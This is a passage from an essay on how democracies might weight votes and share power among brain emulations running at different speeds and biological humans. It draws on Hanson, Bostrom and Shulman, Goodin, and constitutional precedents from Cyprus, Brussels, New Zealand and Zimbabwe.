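for every speed and every number of copies. Setting *s = n* gives *w(n) = n × w(1)*, so a mind at a whole-number speed has that many times the votes of a mind at *s* = 1. Setting *s* to another whole number *p* gives *w(p/n) = (p/n) × w(1)*, so the same holds for every fractional speed. Speeds that are not fractions have to fit in between, provided that running faster never loses anyone votes. If a mind at *s* = 1 has one vote, the only possible rule is *w(s) = s*.

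If voting weight rises more slowly than speed, a fast emulation can gain votes by splitting into slower copies. With square-root weights a kilo-em has about 32 votes, but the same money would run a million milli-ems with about 31,600 votes between them. If all thousand fast emulations in the example did this, their share of the vote would rise from 3.1% to 96.9%. A cap of ten votes has the same problem, because a kilo-em could split into 100 copies at *s* = 10 and recover its full 1,000 votes. The cap would limit only people who were unable or unwilling to copy themselves.

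If votes rise faster than speed, emulations can gain votes by pooling their money to run one of them faster. For example, if votes equalled the square of speed, a thousand emulations at human speed would have a thousand votes in total, but a single emulation running at a thousand times human speed on their pooled money would have a million. The others would have to give up nearly all their own running time, which copies who trust one another might be more willing to do than strangers.

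A similar result exists for the digital currency Bitcoin. Computers called miners compete to add each block of transactions to its records, and a miner's chance of winning the reward is proportional to the computing power it contributes. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) shows that only the proportional rule meets five conditions: it never charges miners, hands out the whole reward, ignores miners' names, gives no advantage to a miner who splits into many accounts, and gives none (in a weak sense) to miners who pool their power. As with votes, rewards based on the square root of computing power encourage splitting, and rewards based on its square encourage pooling.

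This result assumes that miners care only about their average reward. If miners dislike risk, they benefit from pooling because it makes their rewards steadier, and no rule that pays anything can satisfy the conditions. A proportional rule works again if each miner gets a guaranteed share of every reward instead of a chance at all of it. Weighted votes are like guaranteed shares, because every citizen's votes count at every election. Hanson also mentions random juries of voters as something emulations might try. If jurors were drawn in proportion to speed, each citizen would again have only a chance of taking part.

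Costs are not exactly proportional to speed. Memory costs the same however slowly a mind runs, so several slow minds get slightly less subjective time for their money than one fast mind, and they could gain a little voting power by merging. At the top of Hanson's range for memory costs, two milli-ems would gain about 0.05% by merging. At the fastest speeds, costs rise more steeply than speed, so minds could gain votes by splitting into slower copies, until the copies were slow enough for costs to be proportional again.

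Another advantage of linear weights over equal voting is that the state doesn't have to decide who counts as a separate person. Two copies at half speed have the same total vote as the original at full speed, whether the law calls them one citizen or two. A new AI citizen such as Emma would acquire votes by running and would not need an ancestor to share one. The rule doesn't stop a company from running a million Emmas that all support it, but a million votes would require as much running time as a million minds.

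Square-root weights could still work if the law applied the square root to the combined speed of a person and all their copies. The law would then have to track who was copied from whom and divide votes among the copies, which is also what makes equal voting hard to run. It still wouldn't address a million unrelated people like Emma.

Giving extra weight to the badly off raises a harder problem. That aim can justify square-root weights, as in the case of the kilo-em and the 900 humans, but these weights give a fast em more total votes if it splits into many slow copies. Under this view, a million slow copies really would have a larger combined stake than the kilo-em they came from. The weights would then be accurate, but anyone with enough money could still create larger stakes by making copies.

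### Votes for sale

The proportionality that protects linear weights against splitting also lets people buy votes. If speed is proportional to spending on computing, then so are votes. In the LessWrong thread, one reply to the question about ten times the votes was that this "approximately means 'more power to rich people'". Someone answered that the first emulations would be copies of rich people anyway. A better answer accepted the point but predicted that buying speed would not be the most cost-effective way to turn money into political influence, since plenty of other ways already exist.

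Whether that prediction holds depends on the period over which speed is measured. A buyer needs a little over two million votes to outvote everyone else in the example electorate. If votes are based on speed on polling day, getting that many takes 15 hours of running, or about 3,400 years of computing at human speed. If they are based on average speed over the term, it takes about eight million years of computing, roughly 2,300 times as much and twice what all the emulations in the country already use. Advertising and lobbying might well be cheaper.

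But the price is lower than these figures suggest, because a fast mind can work. If an emulation's wages cover its running costs, its votes are free, both to itself and to any cause it reliably supports. Political power would then be a by-product of employment. Overcoming Bias predicts that bosses would run fastest, partly because faster minds win arguments and can coordinate more work, and imagines one very fast boss filling a thousand or more of a firm's top management jobs. Hanson also expects speeds to settle into clumps about eight times apart, forming a class system. Under speed-weighted voting, each step up would multiply a citizen's votes by eight, so three steps would multiply them by 512.

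The rule also penalizes bad luck. An emulation that loses its job and halves its speed to save money loses half its vote just when unemployment policy matters most to it. Rich biological humans gain no voting power from their wealth unless they pay to run emulations who will vote their way.

Angell and Huseby face a similar objection, because a rich person with many investments has interests in many decisions. They reply that the amount of money at stake does not determine how strong an interest is. A small group about to lose a place important to its way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with a factory to build. They add that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. These replies are a good defense of weighting votes by interests, but not of weighting them by speed, which people buy by the hour.

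Company shareholders already vote in proportion to what they own. *Plurality* describes how this allows a "51% attack", in which somebody buys just over half of a company and then strips its assets at the expense of the other shareholders. A buyer with a majority of a country's subjective time could do much the same by taxing the minority to pay for the computing. Shareholders who see this coming can sell their shares, an option citizens usually lack. Hanson is less alarmed by such markets, and lists sales of votes and citizenship among the practices a competitive emulation society might adopt.

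Economic growth would make the balance in the example short-lived. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks. If the computing power used to run emulations doubled every month while the number of biological humans stayed the same, the humans' share of the vote would fall from half to below 1% in seven months, even if nobody tried to buy an election.

Weighting votes by subjective time makes them only as unequal as the distribution of computing. If every citizen had the same computing budget, all votes would count equally, so a country that wanted to use this rule fairly would have to start by equalizing those budgets.

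### Metering a mind

Hanson's summary does not explain why the monitoring would be intrusive. One possible reason is that an election office would need to know how much subjective time each emulation had lived, and could not learn this from any simple outside measurement.

Votes in proportion to subjective time require a meter that counts forward steps in the mind itself. Electricity use would not work as a measure, because efficient hardware runs the same mind on less power. Hanson also expects emulations to use reversible computers, which save energy by undoing some of their calculations afterwards. A meter that counted every operation would include the undoing, which adds no subjective time.

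Emulations can advance by different amounts of brain time at each computing step. If one advances a tenth of a millisecond per step and another advances a whole millisecond, the second needs a tenth as many steps for the same subjective day, so allotting votes by steps would undercount its time. If votes were allotted by brain time instead, anyone willing to run on a cruder model of their own brain could get the same votes with a tenth of the computation, so the law would need a minimum standard of accuracy. An AI that copies no particular brain has no brain time to count, and officials would have to invent a way to convert its computation into subjective time.

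Bitcoin measures computing power without inspecting anyone's machine. Chen and colleagues describe a version in which miners submit many solutions to moderately hard puzzles. Each solution is a sample, and with enough of them the system can estimate every miner's power quite accurately. The method doesn't carry over to emulations, because solving puzzles proves only that somebody has a fast computer. A rich citizen could run their mind very slowly and use a separate, very fast computer to solve the puzzles.

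Random inspections might work better. If officials checked each emulation's speed at 100 random moments in the term, the citizen who sped up for 15 hours would have about a 4% chance of being caught at *s* = 1,000. If caught, that citizen would get about 11 votes instead of one. The average would be 1.43 votes, the same as under continuous metering. But each person's result would depend partly on luck, and the inspectors would still need access to every machine.

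Votes in proportion to subjective time could either count or exclude rest. Biological humans sleep for about a third of their lives, and nobody proposes reducing their votes for it. Overcoming Bias suggests that employers who want workers back quickly would run their sleep and leisure very fast. An emulation might work for 12 subjective hours at *s* = 1,000 and then rest for 12 at *s* = 8,000. Its average speed would be about 1,780, which would be its voting weight if rest counted. If only work counted, its weight would be about 890, or half as much.

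A citizen might also run a mind that does nothing except accumulate subjective time. Telling that apart from sleep, meditation or boredom would mean examining the mind's thoughts, which is far worse than timing it, so counting all running time seems the only tolerable rule. An idle mind costs as much to run as a busy one of the same speed and earns nothing, so its votes are at least expensive. However, replaying a recording of one dull afternoon's stored states a thousand times takes very little computing, so the law should probably count only states that the machine has freshly calculated.

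A complete speed log would show when a person slept, how hard their employer drove them, when their money ran out and perhaps when they panicked and sped up to think. Angell and Huseby concede in a note that collecting the data for proportional votes might intrude too far on people's privacy, and that concern is stronger for a log covering every hour of four years. Biological humans, whose speed is always one, would need no log, so the state would monitor only some of its citizens.

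An auditor that forgets what it has seen, like the one Bostrom and Shulman suggest for searching computers, could reduce the intrusion by reading the log and releasing only a single number. If speeds settle into clumps eight times apart, the office might need to know only which clump a citizen belongs to. Rounding would also protect the secret ballot, because a ballot worth exactly 1,777.8 votes could identify the person who cast it, while many citizens might cast ballots worth 1,000. But averages over a term would rarely fall on the clumps, and every rounding rule creates a threshold that some citizens would pay for extra speed to cross.

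## Separate governments or chambers for different speeds

Under both equal voting and speed-weighted voting, kilo-ems and biological humans vote in the same elections. A country could instead let people at each speed govern themselves. It would then rarely have to decide how much a kilo-em's vote should count relative to a human's, because the two groups would seldom vote on the same question.

Hanson's forecast suggests that such groups may form anyway, since he thinks cities may split into regions for the different speed clumps. One reason is that two people can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals travel between them faster than they can react. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other for this. The limit is under two kilometres for the next clump up, at *s* = 8,000, and 120 kilometres for the next clump down, at *s* = 125. Fast emulations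 who work together would therefore run on machines in the same district, while a milli-em's computer could be almost anywhere.

Hanson forecasts where emulations would live and how they would rank, but the case for giving each speed its own government comes from general democratic theory. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that neighbours have had reason to share a government because they usually deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty, so standing rules serve them better than bargaining afresh each time. Nearness was only a proxy for those dealings. Now that people affect each other across the world, Goodin argues, political authority should follow the dealings themselves.

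Goodin's argument is about globalisation, but it applies at least as well to speed. A ten-minute chat with a biological human takes a kilo-em almost a subjective week. The same chat with someone in the next slower clump takes 80 subjective minutes, which is tedious but possible. Kilo-ems would presumably do most of their business with other kilo-ems, so by Goodin's test they should make most of their rules together.

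Separate governments could also set their own terms of office, deadlines and notice periods. A 30-day deadline for appealing against an eviction gives a milli-em only 43 subjective minutes, though a single parliament could fix this by writing "30 subjective days" into the law. It would be harder for a single parliament to keep up with events among faster citizens. If a new kind of fraud appears among kilo-ems on a Monday, by Thursday it has been going on for eight subjective years, and a parliament of biological humans has barely heard of it.

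### One tax bill under three designs

Suppose someone in the example country proposes a 20% tax on the rent of computing hardware, with the proceeds shared equally among citizens. Hanson estimates that emulations would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, so the tax would add roughly a tenth to the cost of running a mind. A kilo-em on a fixed budget would have to slow to *s* = 909, losing 91 subjective years per calendar year.

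One unit of money in the table is the cost of running one mind at *s* = 1 for a year. The table leaves out the computers that biological humans own for other purposes.

| Group | Citizens | Tax paid by each | Payment to each | Likely vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.09 | For |
| Fast emulations | 1,000 | 91 | 0.09 | Against |
| Slow retired emulations | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | For |

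The payment would keep a retiree running for about 80 years. In a single election with equal votes, the bill would pass by 1,010,000 to 1,000. With speed-weighted votes, it would still pass, by 1,000,010 to 1,000,000, and the retirees' ten weighted votes would decide it.

Full territorial separation would give each group its own land, machines, parliament and treasury, and the groups would deal with each other by treaty. The fast parliament would reject the tax. The human parliament could pass it, but nobody in its territory would owe anything. The slow parliament could raise less than one unit to share among 10,000 people. If the fast territory imported its electricity or chips from the humans, they could still raise money from it by taxing those exports. The dispute would then become a trade negotiation, and neither side's citizens could vote on the other's decision.

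Governments could instead overlap. In the 1990s the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed what they called functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions. Each public service, such as schools or courts, would have its own government, which would cover the people who use the service and could tax them. People or whole communities could switch providers. A fast emulation might belong to a fast court system and to the same flood-defence board as its human neighbours. Some governments already overlap. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, quote a 1970 count by the political scientist Robert Dahl of 1,467 separate political entities in the New York metropolitan region, and eleven layers of government over the town of Fridley, Minnesota.

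Under this design, the members of the fast court system could vote for a hardware charge to pay their judges. The example bill is harder to assign to a jurisdiction because it moves money from one group to another without funding a service, and fast emulations would leave any jurisdiction that adopted it. The state could make membership compulsory, but that would end the competition Frey and Eichenberger wanted.

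Single-purpose governments also raise the question of whether votes should be weighted. Goodin defends one vote each in a general parliament because it handles so many subjects that people's stakes roughly even out. Stakes may not even out on a school board or a water board, and Goodin thinks votes there might have to be weighted by stakes. A computing authority would be an extreme case, since a kilo-em uses a million times as much computing as a milli-em.

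The remaining design keeps one state but gives each speed its own chamber, and a law needs a majority in every chamber. The hardware tax would pass among the humans and the retirees but fail among the fast emulations, where 501 people, about 0.05% of all citizens, could stop it. The same rule would let biological humans block a bill to turn farmland into data centres. It would favour bills that offer something to every group, so the fast chamber might well accept a hardware tax that paid for power stations.

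### Separate majorities in Cyprus and Brussels

Cyprus wrote a similar rule into its constitution at independence. Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*, from the US Library of Congress, describes a House of Representatives with 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members, though a split by population would have been 40 and 10. The two groups sat together, but any tax, change to election law or law on separate town councils needed a majority of each group, so eight Turkish Cypriot members could block a tax.

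As Papastylianos explains in *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, the constitution reserved 30% of civil service posts for Turkish Cypriots. Their leaders wanted the quota met at once, but Greek Cypriot leaders said it applied only as far as was practical. In this dispute, Turkish Cypriot leaders used their power to block tax laws, and the two communities ended up passing separate taxes on their own members. The cabinet also voted seven to three for a single army, but the Turkish Cypriot vice-president vetoed it, and paramilitary groups formed on both sides. When the law on town councils expired at the end of 1962, no replacement could win a majority in both communities, so the towns had no legal councils.

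In November 1963 President Makarios proposed abolishing the vetoes and the separate majorities. Fighting broke out the next month and killed 166 people in under two weeks, according to Papastylianos.

The voting rule was only one cause of the breakdown, and perhaps not the main one. According to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, the communities had fought in 1958, many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, and some Turkish Cypriots wanted to partition the island. Papastylianos puts much of the blame on how politicians on both sides understood their roles, but also points out that the constitution had no safeguard in case the two communities refused to work together. A state with speed chambers could fill that gap with a default, such as continuing last year's budget until the chambers agree. In an emulation economy that doubled every month, though, that budget's share of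 the economy would fall to about one four-thousandth of its original level in a year.

Brussels has a better record. Its regional parliament has 72 French-speaking and 17 Dutch-speaking members, and a government needs a majority in each group. Cian De Greve, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, writes that this worked reasonably well for more than 30 years. But after the June 2024 election the parties took 613 days to form a government, according to The Brussels Times' *Deal done for new Brussels Government* (2026). The new coalition holds nine of the 17 Dutch-speaking seats, the smallest possible majority.

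Some French-speaking politicians accused the Dutch-speaking parties of using their protected position to block the city. De Greve, writing before the deal, thought the real dispute was between left and right and language was the excuse. That seems plausible because the system had worked well for 30 years, but the double majority still required the parties to settle the dispute twice, once in each language group.

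A deadlock of 613 days would last nearly 1,700 subjective years for a kilo-em and less than 15 hours for a milli-em. Slow retirees could reject every offer and hardly notice the delay, while fast emulations lived under an outgoing government for longer than most states have existed. Requiring separate majorities would therefore give slow citizens a large bargaining advantage.

### What the groups would still share

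Separation works best for matters that stay inside one group. Cyprus gave its two communal chambers control of religion, education, culture and personal status, and chambers for speed groups could also handle working hours and most contracts. Energy, land, hardware, defence and property law are harder to divide because they affect more than one group. Fast emulations and retirees would buy chips from the same factories. Data centres would compete for land with the farms that feed biological humans. An attack on a shared power station would stop everybody's computers. If biological humans invested their savings in the fast economy, fast legislators would write the laws governing that property. At a thousand times human speed, a parliament elected every four subjective years would change 250 times in a calendar year.

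Slow retirees may care most about defence, although they experience the least subjective time. Hanson notes that instability in the surrounding civilisation would limit how long they survive. A century feels like about five weeks to a milli-em, which runs at a thousandth of human speed, so if the wider society collapsed once a century, a retiree at that speed would face a collapse roughly every subjective month.

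The best-known answer to who should have a say over shared matters is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. A narrower rule would give a vote only to people who must obey the law in question, so the fast emulations could decide alone how much hardware they run. Goodin rejected the narrower rule in a 2007 paper, which Knowledge Should Be Free's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021) summarises. The paper's example is a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but affects everyone who fishes the same waters. Similarly, if a fast parliament decided to double its members' hardware, everybody else would pay more for electricity. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, still hold that even the best version of the narrower rule needs the all-affected principle alongside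 it.

The difficulty is knowing whom a decision affects before it is made. If fast emulations vote to double their hardware, humans are affected, and if they vote not to, perhaps nobody is. So the list of voters would depend on the result of the vote. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, compared with leaving things as they are. But somebody must choose which options go on the ballot, and almost anything could be an option. Goodin concludes that the principle, taken seriously, means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere."

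Applying this to speeds would undo the separation. Goodin offers two fallbacks. In the 2007 paper, Goodin accepts that worldwide voting is impossible and turns to international law, which would make those who take a decision compensate outsiders whom it harms. The fast state could then expand its hardware if it paid the humans for their higher electricity bills. This would require a court that both sides obeyed. In the later chapter, Goodin proposes a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders has a vote, while local matters stay local. The example country would then have a common parliament for energy, land, hardware, defence and property, with speed governments beneath it.

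Goodin would give each person one vote in the higher tier, as long as it handled enough different subjects for people's stakes to balance. A common parliament for groups living at different speeds might not meet that condition. Biological humans would have more at stake in farmland and fast emulations in chips, but if subjective time measures stakes, the kilo-em would have more at stake in nearly everything. Separate governments therefore don't settle the dispute over voting weights on the matters people would fight over hardest, though they do reduce the number of decisions it affects.

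### Changing speed and changing government

Speed would be an odd basis for citizenship because emulations can change it. An emulation that split its subjective day equally between work at *s* = 1,000 and rest at *s* = 8,000 would finish that day in about 49 seconds. If its government depended on its speed at each moment, it would switch governments and switch back about 1,800 times every calendar day.

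People could also escape the law by slowing down. Suppose fast courts allowed ten subjective years to bring a fraud case. A kilo-em could cheat its business partners and then slow down to *s* = 0.001. The time limit would run out in less than four calendar days, which the em would experience as about five minutes. Courts would have to apply the law for the speed at which a person acted, whatever their current speed, and treat debts the same way. Membership could depend on average speed over a period, or on a registered home speed that citizens could change only after giving notice. Either rule would require a log of citizens' speeds, which is what makes speed-weighted voting intrusive, though this log could perhaps be less precise.

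Chambers would be cheap to take over. A citizen could make 10,001 copies at *s* = 0.001, outnumber the slow retirees and win a veto over every law in the country. Running those copies for a year would cost as much as running one kilo-em for less than four days. Speed weights inside the chamber wouldn't help, because everybody in it runs at the same speed. The slow chamber would need the same divided votes, waiting periods or copying licences as equal voting, and need them more urgently, because a takeover would win a veto and not just extra votes. Biological humans couldn't count on controlling the chamber for *s* = 1 either, because any emulation could enter it by running at human speed. Only a chamber reserved for biological humans would avoid that, and it would guarantee representation by kind of person rather than by speed.

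Some speeds might have few citizens. A lone emulation at *s* = 30,000 could hardly have its own chamber, because it could then veto everything. Cyprus had a similar problem with its Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics, who belonged to neither main community. Each group had to join one of the two for voting, and all chose the Greek side. The equivalent here would be to assign people at rare speeds to the nearest clump, which would leave a few of them voting with others whose lives run several times faster or slower than theirs.

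Giving every clump a chamber would make existing law harder to change, because each chamber adds a veto. The range from milli-em to kilo-em is a factor of a million, enough for seven or eight clumps. If each chamber independently approved four bills in five, three chambers would pass about half of all bills and eight would pass about a sixth. Real chambers would bargain, so these figures are probably too low.

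### Whether separation would create castes

Separate governments would add a political division to the class system that Hanson expects speed clumps to create. He expects other emulations to see retirees in virtual spaces only on request. If retirees also had their own parliament, a fast emulation might never encounter them as fellow citizens.

An emulation with enough money could move up a speed class, at about eight times the running cost for each step. Biological humans cannot change their speed, so they would be closer to a caste. Kolodny's ideal of social equality counts against giving each speed class its own government, while Christiano's support for partial autonomy allows some separation. Both philosophers could probably accept speed governments beneath a common parliament in which every citizen has the same vote, but full territorial separation would leave no place where a human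 and a kilo-em counted equally.

Much would depend on whether people could choose their group, and leaders may not want them to. During the dispute over town councils in Cyprus, Turkish Cypriot leaders opposed letting citizens choose their council because they feared for their community's cohesion. If a fast government lost a large taxpayer whenever someone retired to a slower speed, it would have a financial reason to make leaving difficult. The common government should therefore keep the register of who belongs where, and the speed governments should have no power to refuse a transfer.

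## Guaranteed power for slow humans: Bostrom and Shulman's compromise

A common parliament with one vote per citizen protects biological humans only while they make up enough of the electorate. In the example country they start with 98.9% of the votes. If the fast emulations doubled in number every month, they would outnumber biological humans after ten months, and after 17 months biological humans would cast less than 1% of the votes. Laws on divided votes or copying licences could prevent this, but a majority can repeal them.

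Shulman and Bostrom write that if digital minds became an enormous supermajority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and property rights. Humans might depend on both by then, because competition from digital minds could push wages below what a human needs to survive. An equal basic income would not support humans, because it would shrink towards the subsistence level of a digital mind. Paying recipients according to how much they benefit would also fail humans, since the money that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

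*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post written for Arb Research, replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that nobody else gets, and few people call this unfair discrimination, so a state could give humans more because they need more. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but voters would still have to approve the higher payments, and most of them would not be human.

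### Eight hundred upheavals in one lifetime

Humans could also lose power without being outvoted, if the institutions that protect them keep collapsing. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their historical frequency but ran on digital time, a human would have to survive an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifespan. They give no figure, but a simple assumption produces one. Suppose a kilo-em society has one upheaval every 100 subjective years. That is one every 36.5 calendar days, so an 80-year human life would contain

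*80 × 1,000 / 100 = 800*

upheavals. A kilo-em with a career of 200 subjective years would see two. A milli-em that lived 80 subjective years would see 800,000.

If each upheaval left human property and rights intact 99% of the time, a person's chance of keeping them through all 800 would be about one in 3,100. To have a 99% chance over a lifetime, humans would need protections that failed in only about one upheaval in 80,000, or once in eight million years of kilo-em history. Bostrom and Shulman therefore call for "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

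The figure of 800 is probably too high, because some causes of upheaval don't speed up with thought. Armies still have to cross land, and harvests can fail only once a year. If nine-tenths of upheavals depended on slow physical events, about 80 would remain. But Bostrom and Shulman expect digital societies to be tempting targets, because an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can keep the hardware and everything it produces.

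Fast voters would also have less reason than humans to make sacrifices for such stable institutions. Two upheavals in a career would be bad for them, but people have lived through worse. Humans therefore can't rely on the fast majority to want as much protection.

### One ten-thousandth of everything

The compromise in both papers concerns resources. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Speed is one way to achieve this, since a digital mind can spend money to live more subjective years per calendar year and a human mostly cannot. A simple utilitarian would give all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it stopped being useful.

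Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that for an ordinary human it may be more than 90% as good as humans getting everything, because digital minds would make total resources so large. Both sides give up little and avoid the outcome they fear most. Shulman and Bostrom add that the split hedges against moral error and reduces conflict.

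The forum post objects that Bostrom and Shulman never explain the 90% figure. Presumably they think extra resources matter less and less to people who are already very rich. But the post points out that Bostrom's earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* suggested that future humans might find expensive new ways to live extremely well.

A rough calculation, not Bostrom and Shulman's own, shows when the figure holds. It assumes that every tenfold increase in the energy available to humans adds the same amount to their welfare, and it counts only gains over today. The energy figures come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on what could follow if AI sped up research. The last row treats every star as if it were the Sun.

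| Energy to divide | Total (today's human use = 1) | Humans' 0.01% | Share of the possible gain humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 10,000 | 1 | 0% |
| The Sun's whole output | 5 trillion | 500 million | 69% |
| All stars in the galaxies we could reach | 5 × 10³³ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 88% |

On this assumption, digital minds would have to settle other galaxies for the split to be roughly as good for humans as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. On Earth alone, humans would be left with today's energy supply, although better technology would make it go further. A new emulation society would have to offer humans much more than 0.01%.

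In a later paper, Bostrom and Shulman propose higher floors, and they describe the arguments for them as plausible but progressively weaker. The first is that everybody should get at least a fantastically good life, the second that everybody should get at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, and the third that humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. A quadrillionth each for eight billion people is only 0.0008% of the total. A 10% share would be much safer, since even on Earth alone it would keep 75% of the possible gain by the same calculation.

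The best time to make such a bargain is before anyone knows who will be powerful, because once one side has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China, each of which should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having everything. If humans can upload their minds, they have another reason to agree early, because people choosing the rules cannot be sure whether they will live under them as humans or as digital persons. Alexander and Simon (2026) make this point about rights in general in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*.

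### From a share of resources to a share of power

Neither paper proposes a rule for how a citizen's speed should affect their vote. Shulman and Bostrom hold that subjective time is the right measure of how much wellbeing a longer life adds, but they don't turn this into voting weights. Their discussion of votes concerns copies of digital minds, and they don't suggest reserved seats or a veto for humans. The electoral versions below extend their idea.

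The 0.01% split doesn't carry over directly to votes. A tiny share of an enormous fortune is still a lot of money, but 0.01% of the votes would almost never change a result. A guarantee of political power has to give humans either enough votes to change results or a veto.

One form of guaranteed power is a minimum share of the vote. A constitution could raise the weight of human votes whenever they fell below 10% of the total, borrowing the paper's figure for resources. After 17 months of monthly doubling, each human vote would count about 15 times. If humans voted together, they would decide any contest in which the other voters split more evenly than about 56 to 44, but they would lose by 90 to 10 if the others all agreed.

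Reserved seats in parliament would have the same limit. Ten seats out of a hundred would also give humans representatives who could question ministers, sit on committees and trade their support, but a united majority could still outvote them.

A veto would let human representatives block a law even if everybody else supported it. The constitution would list the subjects, such as human pensions, farmland and changes to the list itself, on which a law needed the consent of most human representatives. The list should be short. In Cyprus, the rule that tax laws needed a separate majority in each community was used as leverage in a dispute about civil service jobs, so a list limited to what humans need to live would be safer than one that included all taxation.

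A veto can only stop laws. If data centres outbid farms for land until food cost more than a human pension, humans would have no law to veto. They would also need a guaranteed income that grew with the economy, which a fixed percentage of resources would provide. The resource compromise and the veto therefore work better together than either does alone.

### Reserved seats in New Zealand and Zimbabwe

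New Zealand's parliament created four seats for Māori, the country's indigenous people, in 1867, when their population would have justified about 15. The number stayed at four until electoral reform in the 1990s. It now depends on how many voters of Māori descent choose the Māori electoral roll over the general one, and it has been seven since 2002.

These seats have sometimes mattered a great deal. After the 1946 election the Labour Party governed with 42 seats, including all four Māori seats, to its opponents' 38. In 2023 Te Pāti Māori, the Māori Party, won six of the seven Māori seats, two more than its share of the national party vote entitled it to, so parliament grew by two members.

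The Māori seats have weak legal protection, however. An ordinary majority of parliament could abolish them, while changing key rules for the general electorates takes a three-quarters vote of parliament or a referendum. The seats have lasted 159 years because successive majorities have left them in place. If seats for biological humans lasted 159 subjective years in a parliament of kilo-ems, they would be gone in 58 calendar days.

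New Zealand's current formula would also do little for biological humans. It allocates seats in proportion to the roll, so a group with under 1% of the voters would get about one member in a parliament of 120. Humans would need a fixed number of seats, like the original four Māori seats, but enough to give them more than their share of the population, where the original four gave Māori less.

Zimbabwe tried something closer to this for a minority that was giving up power. Its 1980 independence constitution set aside 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for a separate, mainly white electoral roll, although white people were only a few per cent of the population. For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the house could remove the seats. Parliament abolished them in 1987, as soon as this protection ended. Most biological humans would outlive a seven-year guarantee, though it would last 7,000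 subjective years for a kilo-em.

### Whether the guarantee discriminates

Both papers contain two principles that seem to rule out privileges for biological humans. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, they have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. A person and a faithful emulation of that person are an obvious case for both.

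The forum post argues that the first principle is badly named, because someone who thinks only biological neurons can be conscious could accept it and still deny that digital minds have any interests. This criticism is fair but stops mattering once everyone agrees that emulations are conscious.

Bostrom and Shulman allow two possible exceptions concerning status. In Mary Anne Warren's theory, relationships can raise a being's status, so babies and pets count for more than their abilities alone would justify. In Shelly Kagan's theory, a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that created that human could easily have produced typical human faculties.

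Bostrom and Shulman also hold that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. A doctor may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because that patient will benefit more. Parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers, and people should keep their promises. Digital minds may need different rules about reproduction because they are so easy to copy. The principles may also need limits so that society can agree on a workable settlement.

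Promises could be a good basis for guaranteeing humans power. If everybody had to accept the settlement before being scanned, each emulation would remember agreeing to it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share responsibilities, much as we hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did, so later copies might inherit the promise too. But this argument does not cover an AI that isn't a copy of a particular person's brain, because it never agreed to anything.

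The difference in copying is a reason to define the guarantee by a person's circumstances instead of their species. It could protect citizens who cannot copy themselves or change speed. All biological humans would qualify, and so could an emulation that agreed to run on hardware locked to *s* = 1 with copying disabled. This would avoid the main problem with a chamber for slow citizens, which is that anybody could take it over by making slow copies.

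It would also partly answer the objection that guaranteed power is a hereditary privilege. A human child born after the settlement would automatically have the protection, but an ordinary emulation created on the same day would not. During one 80-year human life, kilo-ems would live under this arrangement for 80,000 subjective years. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They reply that most people think it acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

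The analogies to elderly and disabled people and to the Royal Family support a guaranteed income for humans, and perhaps a right to keep their property, but not guaranteed votes. Elderly and disabled people vote on the same terms as everyone else, and the Royal Family has kept its wealth and status while giving up nearly all its power.

Alexander and Simon offer better support for a veto. They argue that humans, as a vulnerable class, might be entitled to extra protection from AI, and cite a European Court of Human Rights case, *Çam v. Turkey*, which established that blind people have a right to reasonable accommodation at school. Reasonable accommodation could justify a human veto over laws about food and pensions, because humans would be unusually exposed to harm there. It seems much less likely to justify giving humans 10% of the votes on everything.

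### Voters designed to agree

A guarantee needs supporters who will still honour it when humans are weak. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have good lives and want to preserve the settlement, including when they design later generations.

It is unclear whether digital minds' consent would mean anything if they were designed to give it. Shulman and Bostrom compare designing such minds with raising children. Parents routinely teach children to respect existing institutions, but engineering a child's genes to produce the same attitude would be much more controversial. They see two differences with digital minds. A programmer has no obvious default to leave alone, and so must choose some preferences. It might also be possible to give a digital mind a preference for respecting humans without suppressing other wishes that conflict with it.

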